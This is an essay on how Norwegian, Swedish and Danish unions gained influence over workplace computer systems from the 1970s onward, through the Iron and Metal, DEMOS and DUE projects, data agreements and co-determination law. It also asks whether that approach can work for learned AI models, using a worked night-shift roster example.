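# The Scandinavian collective-resource approach to workplace computers, and whether it works for learned AI systems

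## How Scandinavian unions bargained, and how a learned model differs from a program

The collective resource approach is a strategy for giving workers influence over the computer systems their employers introduce. Trade unions and computer scientists in Norway, Sweden and Denmark developed it in the 1970s and early 1980s, when computers were spreading through factories, offices and newspapers. Its premise was that a worker who joins a project committee without independent advice has little effect on its decisions. The unions therefore built up their own technical knowledge, signed agreements that obliged employers to inform them about planned systems, and in one project helped design a system for their own trade.

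Scandinavian unions won a limited say over workplace computers. Whether the same method can work for artificial intelligence is now a practical question in the countries where it began. On 2 October 2026 the Norwegian government and eight labour and employer organisations reached an agreement on AI at work. It emphasises employee participation and runs until the end of 2029, according to Xinhua's *Norway reaches agreement with labor, employer groups on workplace AI use* (2026). *Tripartite “superpower” to help roll out AI in Norwegian working life* (Scheistrøen, 2026) reports that no other Nordic country has a joint national agreement of this kind. Two months before the agreement, Hilde Nagell, an adviser at the Norwegian think tank Agenda, complained that the union movement has forgotten the clear conditions it once set for new technology. Hagen (2026) reported the criticism in *LO hadde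 en hånd på rattet da datamaskinene kom* (“LO had a hand on the wheel when the computers came”). LO is the Norwegian trade union confederation.

How far the old method can stretch depends partly on the bargaining system that produced it, and partly on how the software has changed.

### Bargaining around 1970

Union membership was high, though estimates differ. The computer scientist Kristen Nygaard, in *How many basic choices do we really make?*, puts Norwegian unionisation at 80 percent. A table in *Bargaining and participation in Norway* shows 46.3 percent of the labour force outside any union in 1977. The table includes people who have no employer, but this probably explains only part of the gap. Membership was concentrated in LO, which had 38.1 percent of the labour force, more than twice as much as all the other unions together.

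Each of the three countries had a dominant union confederation called LO, which bargained with a confederation of employers: NAF in Norway, SAF in Sweden, DA in Denmark. The two sides signed a main agreement that set the rules for all bargaining beneath it. Denmark's system dates from 1899, and Sweden's confederations signed theirs at Saltsjöbaden in 1938. LO and NAF's *Basic Agreement of 1969* (1969) shows Norway's rules shortly before the first union computer project. Its text formed part one of every collective agreement between the two confederations and their members.

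Union members at a workplace formed a local club and elected shop stewards, colleagues who spoke for them to management. A firm with up to 25 workers could have two stewards, and one with more than 750 could have ten. Stewards had access to the firm's departments and could get time off for union courses. They could also make commitments on behalf of the workers they represented, within the terms of the collective agreement.

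In return for this recognition, the unions gave up the right to strike while a collective agreement was in force, nor could employers lock workers out. Disputes about what the agreement meant went first to talks at the workplace, then to the national organisations, and finally to the Labour Court. An employer might well introduce a computer system before the agreement expired, when the union could not strike.

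Employers kept the right to decide how to run the firm. The statutes of SAF, the Swedish employers' confederation, required member firms to keep this right whenever they signed a collective agreement, as the computer scientist Pelle Ehn explains in *Scandinavian Design*. The Norwegian agreement also left decisions with management, but required it to discuss important changes in techniques and methods with the stewards, normally at least once a month. Where jobs and working conditions were at stake, management had to hear the stewards before putting its decision into effect, and could overrule them if it gave its reasons.

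A hearing before a decision takes *effect* can still come after management has made up its mind. If a firm wanted to depart from seniority in choosing whom to lay off, the same section of the agreement let the stewards demand talks between the national organisations within three days, and the disputed layoffs had to wait. The stewards had no comparable power to delay a new machine or production method, and neither did the works councils, which were compulsory in firms with at least 100 employees. The agreement defined the councils as advisory and gave them the task of working for "sound and correct rationalization". Management could also require their members to keep secret what it told them about finances and production plans.

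### The cooperation projects and their critics

Within these rules the confederations worked together to make work more democratic. LO and NAF began a joint cooperation project in 1962. Its researchers, among them the Norwegian psychologist Einar Thorsrud and Fred Emery of the Tavistock Institute in London, first evaluated the idea of employee seats on company boards. *The start of the cooperation project and other postwar developments* (Bolweg, 1976) covers this stage. They then ran trials on the shop floor, which the researcher Thoralf Qvale dates from 1964. The trials drew on Tavistock studies of British coal mines, in which researchers had concluded that a group of workers who shared several tasks and organised them themselves could produce at least as much as workers in ever narrower jobs. This became known as the socio-technical approach, because it treats the machinery and the social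 organisation of work as one design problem.

Nordic Labour Journal's *Workplace cooperation key to Nordic model's success* names the first four trial sites: the steelworks Christiania Spigerverk, NOBØ, Hunsfoss Fabrikker and a Norsk Hydro fertiliser factory at Herøya. The trials showed that industrial work could run this way. But according to Bjerknes and Bratteteig's *User Participation and Democracy* (1995), NAF wanted rationalisation and better organisation from them, while LO wanted to give workers more power. In an evaluation that Ehn quotes, Qvale found that LO's leaders had given ideological support while officials of the individual unions had stayed out of the practical work.

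In Sweden the same ideas went further, but the unions liked the result less. By 1975 SAF was running its own programme, which gave small groups on the shop floor more control over their daily tasks but left the layers of management above them unchanged. Ehn, who sided openly with the unions, concludes that this strengthened management's overall control.

Some unionists and researchers drew a harsher lesson about cooperation in general. They thought that employees who join a management project group without a parallel group of their own are likely to become "hostages", the word Kraft and Bansler (1992) use to describe this theory in *The Collective Resource Approach*. They reasoned that management chooses the problem and hires the experts, while the steward in the group sees proposals late, in technical language, after the alternatives are gone. The steward cannot build the argument needed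 to object, but agreeing makes the union partly responsible for the system. The ban on strikes leaves the union with little but argument.

Wage bargaining had never exposed this weakness, because workers know what they earn and what they need. The Swedish researcher Åke Sandberg, whose distinction Ehn adopts, separated such distribution issues from production issues like the design of a computer system. On production issues, the union's goals were vague and its demands hard to put in figures, the process took a long time, and workers needed technical knowledge as well as shop-floor experience. Nygaard, who had been working with the unions since 1967, thought that sending stewards on the employers' courses would not have solved this. He believed that textbooks for managers and engineers carried their writers' values, so that uncritical study "would make us brainwash ourselves".

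The Norwegian Iron and Metal Workers' Union acted on this view in 1970, when its congress resolved that the union must carry out the necessary studies itself where management would not cooperate. The union applied for research money to gain knowledge "at least equal to that which is available to the employers" (Elgsaas and Hegna, 2009, *The Development of Computer Policies in Government, Political Parties, and Trade Unions*). The resulting project was the first major research project that a Norwegian union had run without the employers (Nygaard and Bergo, 1975, *The Trade Unions*).

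The critics' account of cooperation was incomplete. Swedish employers did more than preach harmony. *Before the Breakdown of the Saltsjöbaden Spirit of Labour Market Cooperation* shows that in the 1960s SAF, the Swedish employers' association, also endorsed the economist Eric Rhenman, who held that conflict between managers and unions was unavoidable and healthy. Kraft and Bansler, though sympathetic to the unions' aims, report that most union officials, stewards and members in Scandinavia supported cooperation with employers. The independent projects also benefited from the goodwill that cooperation had created. Employers at four sites gave the Iron and Metal researchers access to their planning and data processing systems. Nygaard attributes this to the strength of Norwegian unions and their interest in having a responsible influence on company policy.

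### Three written rules, or five years of rosters

Equal knowledge was a sensible goal because the computers of the 1970s ran programmed systems. People had written down the rules these systems followed, so there was something definite to know.

Suppose a planner assigns night shifts on a hospital ward by three rules. Nobody starts a shift less than eleven hours after finishing the last one. Nobody works more than six nights in four weeks. An open night goes to whoever has worked the fewest nights in the past four weeks, and ties go to the person with the shortest service.

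Suppose Thursday night is open. Anna has worked only one night in the past four weeks, but she finishes a day shift at three that afternoon and the night starts at ten, so the rest rule excludes her. Kari and Bjørn have worked two nights each. Kari has been on the ward for four years and Bjørn for nine, so Kari gets the night. If she finds this unfair, her steward can point to the line about ties and propose another, such as taking turns. Both sides can then work out on paper how the new rule would have changed last month's roster.

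Actual programs were rarely so clear. In the 1970s the Swedish state railways wanted to introduce a planning system, ISA-KLAR, in their repair shops. As Ehn describes it, the system combined interviews with the workers and a database of standard work times, and broke each job into steps as small as removing a cotter pin. A mechanic could hardly have checked all of that alone, but the steps and times were recorded, so an expert on the union's side could go through them.

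Nobody writes rules for a learned model. Instead, the supplier collects the ward's rosters for the past five years, about 110,000 entries for sixty employees, with one entry for each person and day. These entries are the training data, and each pairs some facts about the employee with the shift that the head nurse assigned. The software contains a formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters, which start at arbitrary values. A training procedure uses the formula to predict who worked each night, compares the prediction with the roster, and adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have made the prediction better. After many passes through the rosters the parameters settle, and the planner uses them to draw up next week's roster.

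A toy version with four parameters might give each person a score

s = −0.3*n* − 0.05*y* + 0.6*p* − 0.4*r*

where *n* is the number of nights in the past four weeks, *y* is years of service, *p* is 1 for part-time staff and 0 for the rest, and *r* is the number of shifts the person refused in the past year. Among those who have had enough rest, the highest score gets the night. Kari works part-time and has refused nothing, so she scores −0.6 − 0.2 + 0.6 = −0.2. Bjørn is full-time and refused one shift, and scores −0.6 − 0.45 − 0.4 = −1.45. Kari gets Thursday night again.

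Her steward is now in a much weaker position, because no line of code assigns more nights to people who never refuse a shift. The −0.4 came from five years of rosters. In those years the head nurse may have avoided asking anyone who had argued before, or the people who refused may have had small children and the head nurse was being considerate. The number fits both explanations equally well. Nobody at the negotiating table chose it, and nobody can defend it, because the rosters recorded who worked when but not why.

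With four parameters, the steward can see the number for refusals and object to it. Large learned models have millions or billions of parameters and combine the inputs in many layers, so the effect of one parameter depends on many others, and no single number would stand for refusals. Researchers can recover part of what such a model has learned, but this takes specialists and access to the parameters. The two sides also can't just delete an unfair line, as they could in a program. They can change the training data and fit the model again, but this may also move shifts that nobody had complained about. Or they can put written rules around the model, such as the limit of six nights, and bargain over those as before.

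Many workplaces now use an even larger, general-purpose model. A supplier such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google fits the model to an enormous body of text and other material, then rents it to employers for all kinds of tasks. A ward manager could type the three rules into such a model in ordinary Norwegian and ask for a roster. The steward could read those instructions, but the model does not execute them as a computer executes a program. The roster will usually follow them, but that depends on the model's parameters and is not guaranteed. If the manager asks why Kari got the night shift, the model will produce a sensible explanation, but this is another output and may not match how the model produced the roster. The supplier holds the parameters, has no agreement with the ward's union, and may replace the model before the next roster is due.

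### The four projects

The unions developed their approach on programmed systems, mainly in four projects that moved from studying the employers' systems to designing one. The years given below come from Bjerknes and Bratteteig, who say DEMOS ended in 1979 and UTOPIA in 1984. The historian Per Lundin, in *Designing Democracy* (2011), says they ended in 1980 and 1986. The UTOPIA team presented its results at a conference in May 1984, so the 1986 date probably includes work that followed the main project.

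| Project | Country | Years | Union partner | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iron and Metal | Norway | 1971–73 | Norwegian Iron and Metal Workers' Union | Give the union its own knowledge of planning and computer systems, and a basis for acting on it |
| DEMOS | Sweden | 1975–79 | Swedish LO and local unions at four workplaces | Find out how local unions could influence the design and use of computer systems, and what stood in their way |
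| DUE | Denmark | 1977–80 | Danish trade unions | Build up the unions' resources for influencing computer use, and contribute to university teaching on systems development |
| UTOPIA | Sweden and Denmark | 1981–84 | Nordic Graphic Workers' Union | Design computer tools, training and work organisation for skilled newspaper workers |

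## Knowledge of the unions' own: the Iron and Metal project, DEMOS and DUE

In the Iron and Metal project, DEMOS and DUE, unions tried out the idea that they had to understand a computer system for themselves before they could bargain over it. In 1987, Ehn and the Danish computer scientist Morten Kyng, who had worked on DUE, hypothesized that the most important condition for a union to take part in management's design process is "a parallel and independent process of accumulation of knowledge" on the union's side. Kyng still stood by the hypothesis in *Users and computers* (1996), but added that its use depended on social conditions that had since worsened in Scandinavia.

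### Why a seat on the committee was not enough

Around 1970 Scandinavian unions expected conflict over wages and hours, but not over technology. According to Kyng, they assumed that a production problem had one best solution and left management to find it. Nygaard knew from operational research, the use of mathematics to plan how people and equipment work, that this was wrong. In his studies for the Norwegian military in the 1950s, the best plan depended on the objective.

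Suppose a simulation compares two ways of running a workshop. The shop finishes twenty engines a week if each worker repeats one short task, and nineteen if each worker follows an engine from start to finish. The first plan is better if only output matters, but the second may be better for people who want to keep their skills and have some variety in the day. People can therefore accept the simulation's results and still disagree about which plan to choose.

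Nygaard's concern about this came from his own work. With Ole-Johan Dahl he had created Simula, a programming language for such simulations. *The Many Dimensions of Kristen Nygaard* also treats it as the beginning of object-oriented programming. Companies in Norway and Sweden began using Simula in 1965, and Nygaard saw that their analyses would make work more intense and jobs worse. He asked analysts to work out the best plan twice, once for management's objectives and once for the employees', and to give both answers to both sides. Nobody who paid for the analyses took him seriously, so he went to the unions.

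The conflict of interests would matter less if both sides had equal knowledge, but a firm employs engineers and systems analysts and decides what they work on. Unions are good at mobilising members and negotiating, and they can find people with these skills in their own ranks. Few of their members have technical expertise, except in the unions that organise technical staff. Martin, in *Unions, the Quality of Work, and Technological Change in Sweden*, calls management's command over this expertise "virtually exclusive" and argues that a union needs some experts on its own staff even to make good use of outside ones.

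The inequality also concerns the perspective from which a system is described. In *Program Development as a Social Activity*, Nygaard (1986) imagines a systems analyst designing an office system with two employees, Ms Brown and Mr Smith. The analyst sees data flows and records. Ms Brown sees a pleasant colleague who helps her with tasks she finds difficult and should be treated carefully before ten in the morning. If the project's vocabulary covers only data flows, Ms Brown's knowledge of the office never enters the discussion, and she can only argue over details of the analyst's picture. Nygaard called this a perspective monopoly, adapting an idea of the sociologist Stein Bråten.

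This inequality was one reason for the fear that stewards in management's project groups would become "hostages", and another was social. Ehn borrowed from the Norwegian sociologist Sverre Lysgaard the idea that workers defend themselves through an informal collective, with its own norms about who is a good workmate and who is a traitor. The "we-feeling" that holds it together grows where people work close to each other, under similar conditions, and interpret their problems in a similar way. Months in a project group could create the same feeling between a steward and the managers. A steward who has to report back to a group of colleagues is probably harder to win over.

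However, the argument overlooks that management could lend the union its experts and explain its plans honestly, and the union would then know more without any inquiry of its own. Whether this is enough depends largely on who chooses the questions, as the Iron and Metal researchers learned from their own mistake.

### The Iron and Metal project, 1971–73

Nygaard's work with the unions began with a lecture at their school in 1967. A discussion group followed, in which he was the only researcher. The other members came from engineering shops, chemical plants, transport, offices, hotels and the public sector. In 1970 the Iron and Metal Workers' Union, then the largest union in Norway, decided to run its own studies. It asked the Norwegian Computing Center, a research institute Nygaard had been building up since 1960, to carry them out.

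The union applied for money to the Royal Norwegian Council for Scientific and Industrial Research, which had never received such an application before. The council passed it to its committee for the mechanical industry, whose offices were in the employers' association's building. According to Nygaard, the employers' side tried to gain control of the project, but the union got the money and the computing centre got the contract. Nygaard had meant only to supervise, but his boss and a colleague pointed out that if this project failed there would never be another, and he worked on it full time for nearly three years.

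The work started in January 1971. That spring the two researchers presented a plan that the steering committee, the local clubs and the union's national board all liked. The researchers would examine the planning systems at four companies in different parts of the country and interview club members about what they wanted from such systems. Then they would look at how the systems could be modified and draw up guidelines for designers and for union policy. The clubs would comment on the work as reference groups.

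Over the summer Nygaard grew uneasy, at first without knowing why. He gradually saw that the plan would produce reports and inform the two researchers but teach the members little. The members' interview answers would therefore be of little use, and the clubs would have had no practice in acting on the findings. Ehn adds that the plan copied the studies consultants do for managers, who know their goals and have discussed for decades how to apply such results. The unions had hardly begun to discuss what they wanted from a planning system.

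The researchers went back to the steering committee and said that the plan had to change completely. They also insisted on a vote about what the project should count as a result. The new definition read, "We will regard as results actions carried out by the trade unions," whether local or national, as long as they were part of the project or prompted by it. The committee passed it unanimously, so a research report no longer counted as a result by itself.

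The clubs now chose the problems, and the researchers acted as their consultants. About thirty members took part at each company, in groups of six to eight. According to Ehn, the groups met at least twice a week for two to three hours, and between meetings the members drafted proposals and discussed ideas with their workmates. They started from practical problems that every worker knew and sought technical knowledge when a problem required it. They could use consultants and other resources from inside or outside the company, so their independence came more from choosing the questions than from who employed the experts. Members wrote much of the reports themselves and presented them to the rest of the club, which made the important decisions through its usual procedures.

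One club thoroughly studied a production control system and got several important parts of it changed. Another wrote an action programme on company policy, mostly about how the club should plan its own work. Groups also looked back at how workers had taken part in planning a new plant, and proposed reorganising one of the main assembly lines.

Nygaard and Bergo wrote a textbook based on the project in 1973. Hagen gives its title as *Databehandling, planlegging og styring* ("Data processing, planning and control"), with a subtitle presenting it as a primer for the union movement. In a passage Nygaard later translated, he and Bergo said that their own way of thinking had room for "both common interests and unresolved conflicts of interests". They thought this necessary because the unions wanted "a change in the power relations in companies".

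The project did well by its own definition of a result, but that definition was generous. It counted a union club's action programme even if nothing changed on the shop floor, and Nygaard reports a modified computer system at only one of the four companies. He thought the main result was that the unions carried on without the researchers or the project money. There is some support for this, since a chemical workers' club in Askim was the first to demand an agreement on computer systems. Still, most of the evidence comes from people who were involved or sympathetic. The researchers put union work first and similar projects in Sweden and Denmark second, and they never published a full account in English. Nygaard suspected that scholars kept citing the Norwegian reports without reading them.

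### DEMOS and the repair shop at Örebro

DEMOS, short for democratic control systems, began in Sweden in 1975. Computer scientists, sociologists, economists and engineers worked with the local unions at a daily newspaper, a metal factory, a department store and a locomotive repair shop in Örebro. Ehn was on the team, and his account of the repair shop is detailed enough to follow the study-group model step by step.

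The State Railways told the union in 1974 that they would introduce ISA-KLAR, the planning system that split repair jobs into small timed steps. Management set up project groups and gave the union at least one representative in each. After two years in these groups, the union was still dissatisfied with its influence and the information it got. In March 1976 it formed its own group of fourteen members.

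The new group first asked the DEMOS researchers, as "data experts", to check whether the system's times for the various tasks were right. In doing so, it accepted management's framing of the problem, since even accurate times would have left the planning to the computer. In further talks, the researchers and the union agreed that the greater danger was that the work would need less skill, and they turned to the broader question of how the shop should plan its production. Ehn tells this from the researchers' side, so it is hard to know how much the researchers steered the change.

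For the next fifteen months the group investigated how the shop worked. Its members reported that the change from piecework to fixed monthly wages, which the union had won earlier, had been good for solidarity and the quality of repairs. They also reported that tools and spare parts were often missing, so people wasted time searching for them, and that draughts and awkward working positions were damaging workers' health.

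A special group then studied planning and computers. It compared the shop with the principles of Taylorism, the doctrine that managers should plan work in detail and workers only carry it out, and used the comparison to draw as many members as possible into the discussion. Much of this work needed no computer scientist, although it bore directly on ISA-KLAR. A precise time for removing an engine's bolts is of little use if the engine is held up by a missing part.

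The union took these findings into management's project groups. Its representatives asked the groups to solve the problems with planning, materials and work organisation before anyone discussed computer-based timing. The groups continued with technical questions while management and its consultants kept developing the system. How the shop would plan its work in future never got onto the agenda. Ehn calls the union's chances of influencing the design there "more or less illusory". The representatives perhaps needed the knowledge they had gained, but it did not help them much in meetings where management set the agenda.

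So the union took the matter to negotiation. Its group concluded that ISA-KLAR had to stop until the two sides agreed on how to design and use it. The local union demanded and got support from the national union, and management officially accepted the position. Management then appointed groups to construct and test another way of planning the work, each with two repair workers, a supervisor and a production technician. The union's group chose the repair workers from the people who had worked on its own inquiry, and it supported them throughout. The union again had seats in a management group, but this time its members had two years of preparation and the support of their colleagues.

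In practice the repair workers did the design work. They proposed that everyone should be able to do every task, from taking the equipment apart to the final installation, and that the teams should plan their own work. A technical specialist reviewed the proposals and made only minor adjustments. The workers said they had demonstrated that the shop could function well without ISA-KLAR.

In May 1978 the union turned its experience into demands for a lasting agreement, fitted to a Swedish co-determination act that had come into force during the inquiry. Rationalisation should not reduce the need for skilled repair workers or lead to work measurement of any kind. The other demands describe a model for negotiating new systems in general:

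- Before a project starts, the union can negotiate its directives, meaning the instructions that define its task and limits. The union must also approve the design methods.
- The project has to study the effects on employment, the working environment and the organisation of work, as well as the technical and economic side.
- Union representatives and future users take part in the design, with whatever training the union thinks they need.
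- The union gets the resources for an independent investigation of its own alongside the project, and the employer counts the cost as part of the investment.

The last demand would have freed the unions from their dependence on research grants. A firm that paid for a new planning system would also have to pay the people who examined it on the workers' behalf. Bjerknes and Bratteteig remark that the model more or less institutionalizes the conflict between employers and workers. That seems fair, but the DEMOS researchers would hardly have taken it as a criticism, since they assumed that the conflict was fundamental and wanted orderly ways of handling it.

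The DEMOS team did not evaluate the long-term results at Örebro. A 1988 report quoted by Ehn describes a real dialogue between the union and management, and partly credits the union's work since DEMOS. It also mentions that the shop had a new director whose ideas about efficient organisation largely overlapped with the union's. The case doesn't show how the union would have fared with a director who disagreed.

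### DUE and the one-week courses

Researchers worked with the union at Örebro for more than two years, which most clubs could never expect. Researchers in Denmark reached many more people but gave each of them much less help. Their project, DUE, was named for *Demokrati, Udvikling og Edb*, or democracy, development and data processing. Aarhus University's *History and Background* dates the launch to 1976, a year earlier than Bjerknes and Bratteteig do, and describes the project as a cooperation between university researchers, unions, shop stewards and users.

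Nygaard sat on DUE's steering committee, but the Danes soon made it clear that they could manage without him. When two Danish colleagues told him that the Danish Trade Union School had asked for a one-week course, he enthusiastically began discussing how they should run it. They told him he would not take part, except perhaps on the last day, because Danish researchers should handle cooperation with Danish unions. The whole group had agreed that nobody should become indispensable, and Nygaard admits that this was easier to say than to experience.

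Kyng reports that for thirteen years, between 300 and 500 people a year took a one-week course on local union work and computers. That makes 3,900 to 6,500 people in total, compared with roughly 120 in the working groups of the Iron and Metal project. Kyng sums up the strategy as "local action based on central support". The national organisations supplied courses and examples, and the local clubs did their own investigating and bargaining. He thinks the courses played a crucial role for many local unions in Denmark, but he helped build up this work, and attendance figures alone don't show how many clubs went on to influence a system.

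DUE's researchers also worked out ways for people without technical training to study a system. One was the "true story", which presented criticism of an existing system as a story from somebody's working day. Another was to take workers to a workplace that already had computers, where they could question people with similar backgrounds. Both methods gave union groups evidence that a sales presentation was unlikely to contain, without requiring anyone to read a flow chart.

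DUE's researchers first asked groups to formulate goals and then derive demands from them. They later preferred techniques based on "future workshops", in which participants go straight from concrete complaints to concrete wishes. It turned out that people could skip formulating goals. This also corrects the first Iron and Metal plan, which had relied on surveying the union's goals and translating them into demands on systems.

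### The case for cooperation

The socio-technical researchers, who had run the joint trials with employers in the 1960s, could object that a separate union inquiry was a roundabout way to get what managers were already willing to discuss. In Sweden at the end of that decade, both sides blamed narrow, repetitive jobs for their troubles. The unions complained of lost skills and poor health, and the employers could not recruit or keep workers. If both sides wanted the same change, a separate inquiry would take time and harden positions. Workers might learn more about organising production by reorganising it with their managers than by studying it in their own group.

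The Örebro case gives this objection some support. Four years passed between the first news of ISA-KLAR and the union's final demands. The repair workers' proposal included job rotation and teams that planned their own work, much as a socio-technical textbook might recommend, and it came from groups that included a supervisor and a technician. Ehn grants that many of the socio-technical tools are extremely useful. He objected to the assumption of harmony behind them and to what happened to them in practice.

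According to Sandberg, whom Ehn quotes, the Swedish trials of the late 1960s produced interesting ideas, but management and the unions disagreed when they had to decide on a programme of change. Management mainly wanted to solve its personnel problems and gain better control over wages, while the unions wanted influence at several levels of the company. Because the two sides had agreed on the diagnosis, this disagreement emerged only late in the process, when a union without its own analysis had little to support its position.

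The dispute soon became one of principle, which made it hard to settle. People on either side can explain away contrary evidence, by treating conflict as a misunderstanding or harmony as merely apparent. "Not to choose is to choose the harmony perspective," Sandberg wrote, and Nygaard quotes the line with approval. But the argument for independent knowledge can rest on a weaker premise than a fundamental conflict between labour and capital, namely that interests sometimes differ and a union can't tell in advance when they will. Even a union that trusts its employer needs some way to find out whether that trust is justified for a particular system.

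The knowledge a union gathers may leave out some workers. Ehn acknowledges that unions are hierarchical, and that skilled and unskilled workers, or men and women, may want different things from the same machine. Bjerknes and Bratteteig point out that the three projects dealt mainly with organised workers in production. A study group drawn from one trade could understand as little about the work of people in the next room as the analyst did about Ms Brown's office. Voting in the Iron and Metal clubs gave some protection, but only to club members.

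Even a good study group could examine only what management let it see. The Norwegian researchers saw the planning systems because four employers had let them in, and workers at Örebro complained that management told them too little about ISA-KLAR. Hagen reports that many stewards who had taken part in the Norwegian project therefore wanted written agreements that would secure them a say at their own workplaces.

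## Rights to be informed and consulted, from the 1973 data agreement to the 2026 AI agreement

The stewards from the Iron and Metal project had good reason to want written agreements, because a union club can study its workplace thoroughly and still hear about a new system only after management has ordered it. The second element of the collective resource approach therefore placed duties on employers, first through local agreements, then through national ones and finally through law.

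These duties differ in strength. Suppose the manager of the hospital ward wants to buy the roster system in May. If the manager only has to inform the union, the steward receives a description in April and can complain about it. If the manager has to consult the union, he or she must also hear the steward's objections, but may then buy the system unchanged. A duty to negotiate is stronger if the manager may not sign the contract until the talks have ended. The union still can't prevent the purchase, but the supplier's offer may expire during the talks, so the manager has a reason to make concessions. With a veto, the steward could refuse, and the ward would keep its old way of making rosters.

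Unions in Norway, Sweden and Denmark won considerable rights to be informed and consulted, but hardly ever a veto over technology. In Sweden, employers must also negotiate with unions and wait before going ahead.

### From a rubber factory to a national agreement

The first data agreement was made in 1973 at Viking-Askim, a rubber factory south-east of Oslo. Nagell, the think-tank adviser, told Hagen that it was most likely the first in the world. Several other clubs soon had one. Hagen describes these local agreements as forerunners of the wording in the main agreement and in Norway's Working Environment Act. The national clauses are therefore probably a fair guide to what the clubs had asked for, though some clubs may have got more from their own employers.

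Local agreements helped only the clubs strong enough to win one. At the 1973 LO congress, the Iron and Metal Workers' Union demanded that LO negotiate common rules with NAF. LO and NAF signed a general agreement on computer-based systems in 1975. It covered systems for planning and carrying out work, and systems that stored personal data about employees.

Management had to inform the employees through their stewards, early enough for the stewards to give their views before its decisions took effect. The information had to be clear and in language that people without special knowledge could understand. Stewards could also see all the documentation on the programs and machines that the agreement covered.

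A plain summary lets a steward take part in the discussion, but the firm's analysts choose what goes into it. With the full documentation, an expert on the union's side can check whether the summary left out anything important. For a programmed system, the documentation could include the rules themselves, such as the line that breaks a tie over a night shift by giving it to the person with the shortest service. The unions that negotiated this clause were asking for something the firm already had on paper.

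The confederations also agreed that firms should judge a system by its technical, economic and social effects, the last including changes in staffing, the organisation of work and contact between people. The clause moved towards Nygaard's earlier proposal of a second analysis for the employees but did not require one, and a firm could comply with a few paragraphs in a project report.

Under the general agreement, employees could elect a data shop steward, a colleague who represented them on computer systems. LO and NAF's *Basic Agreement of 1978* (1978) allowed a firm with 40 workers three ordinary stewards, in addition to any elected under the computer agreement. Data shop stewards, like other stewards, could take time off for union courses and were paid for negotiations held in working hours.

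A data shop steward in a firm that planned a new stock control system could ask for the documentation, take a course to understand it, consult the workers who would use the system, and present their objections to management. The firm had to allow all of this, but it did not have to change the system.

For personal data the rules came closer to joint decisions. The 1978 main agreement required the two sides at each firm to discuss which personal information the firm could register and how it would store and use that information. A later English wording, reproduced in Law Insider's *Common use of Handling Personal Data Clause in Contracts*, leaves the choice of data with the firm but requires it to draw up the instructions for storage and use "in collaboration with the shop stewards". If they can't agree, either side may take the matter to the central organisations, which for the stewards means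 LO. With planning systems, stewards who objected could only try to persuade the firm.

### When the stewards had to hear

The 1975 agreement kept the weak deadline of the 1969 main agreement, which required a hearing only before a decision took effect. By then a firm might already have chosen a supplier and paid a deposit.

Management had to consult the works councils earlier. The main agreement of 1978 required it to submit larger investments and changes in production methods to the council "before any decision is made" and early enough for the council's opinion to influence the outcome. However, the council remained advisory, and its secrecy rule could require a member who learned of a planned computer system to keep it from the colleagues who would work with it. Study groups like those in the Iron and Metal project could not have worked under such secrecy.

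LO's booklet *Hovedavtalen 1978–81* contained both the main agreement and the renewed computer agreement, with comments from LO's legal office, so a steward could look up both sets of rules together. A well-prepared steward could raise a system in the works council while it was still a budget item, then use the computer agreement to get the documentation. It is unclear whether many did so.

Disputes followed the same route as any other under the main agreement, and the club could not strike. In a case about the meaning of the main agreement itself, only LO and NAF could go to the Labour Court. A club that thought its employer had explained a system badly had to convince LO that the case was worth bringing.

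In November 1980 Nygaard summed up the agreements for trade unionists in Christchurch, New Zealand. According to a local newspaper report, *Agreements on new technology ‘still few’*, he named the right to information about new systems, the right to retraining, and the right to take part in systems development. His audience had few such agreements of their own, so he could be expected to present the Norwegian example at its strongest, but his list did not include a right to refuse a system.

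By 1982 the general agreement covered technological development as well as computers, and its title had changed to match. The state's main agreement with its own employees for 1980–82 had a whole part on computer technology, with rules for planning, introducing and changing systems. Norwegian main agreements of the 2020s still include the computer agreement as a supplement. Under its current wording, the two sides should discuss how employees can help develop or choose a system before the firm makes its final decision, which largely fixes the old weakness in timing. The firm also pays for expert help unless the two sides have agreed otherwise beforehand, something similar to what the union at Örebro demanded in 1978.

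### The Working Environment Act

An agreement between LO and NAF did not cover people whose employer was outside their system. The Working Environment Act, which the Norwegian parliament passed in 1977, put a similar duty on employers in general. According to *User Participation* (Bjerknes and Bratteteig, 1994), section 12 of the Act required employers to keep workers and their representatives informed about the systems used for planning and performing work, and about planned changes to those systems. Employers also had to train workers sufficiently and let them take part in the design.

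The rule is now in section 4-2 of the 2005 Act. The employer must keep employees and their representatives continuously informed about such systems, give them the training they need to understand them, and involve them in designing them. This goes further than consultation, but it doesn't require the workers' agreement. A firm could comply by holding design workshops with its staff and then choosing a design they opposed.

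The duty to inform continuously has become more useful over time. Most consultation rights start from a decision point, an identifiable moment when management decides something and a union can negotiate over it. Section 4-2 does not depend on a decision point, so it applies on the day the firm buys a system and also a year later, when the system works differently.

The Act is also enforced differently. The Labour Inspection Authority can order an employer to comply, so a union does not need its confederation to take the case to the Labour Court, and workers without a union can complain too. But an inspector can more easily establish that a meeting took place than that it influenced anything. If an employer uses a system to monitor employees, chapter 9 also requires the employer to discuss the measure with the representatives as early as possible, tell the employees its purpose, practical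 consequences and likely duration, and regularly review with the representatives whether it is still necessary.

Hagen traces section 12 to the data agreements, and so to the union projects. Bjerknes and Bratteteig treat the modernised Act as a result of LO and NAF's cooperation projects, and describe its main idea as workers controlling and being responsible for their own work. Both accounts can be true because the idea of responsible, self-organising work belongs to the socio-technical tradition, while the duty to explain planning systems closely resembles the 1975 agreement. If so, section 12, one of the most durable results achieved by the critics of cooperation, came partly from the cooperation projects.

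The law's effect depends on whether firms know how to apply it. In March 2026 a forum of employers, unions and authorities in the offshore industry discussed how workers could take part when companies introduce AI. Havtil (2026), the industry's safety regulator, had asked the organisations what they were doing to put the duty into practice, including when and how workers should take part. Activity was limited overall, and Havtil's inspections had not yet found a clear improvement across the industry. One would expect the duty to work best in this industry because it is heavily unionised and has a long tradition of safety representatives.

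### Sweden's duty to wait

Sweden took a more ambitious route with its Co-determination Act of 1976, which came into force at the start of 1977 and does not mention computers. Under section 11, an employer planning an important change in its business must call the local union to negotiations before deciding, if the two have a collective agreement. Under section 12, the union can demand negotiations on other matters. In both cases the employer must normally wait until the talks are over. The Act allows exceptions for urgent matters, but these are narrower under section 11.

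If the local talks fail, the union can demand national talks, and the employer has to wait for those too. Suppose a hospital in Sweden calls its union to talks about a roster system on 1 March. By default, the Act gives the parties two weeks to meet, so they meet by 15 March. If they disagree and the union asks for national talks the next day, the limit is three weeks, so that meeting may take place as late as 6 April. In that case, the hospital can't lawfully sign the contract for at least five weeks. An employer who signs anyway may have to pay the union damages.

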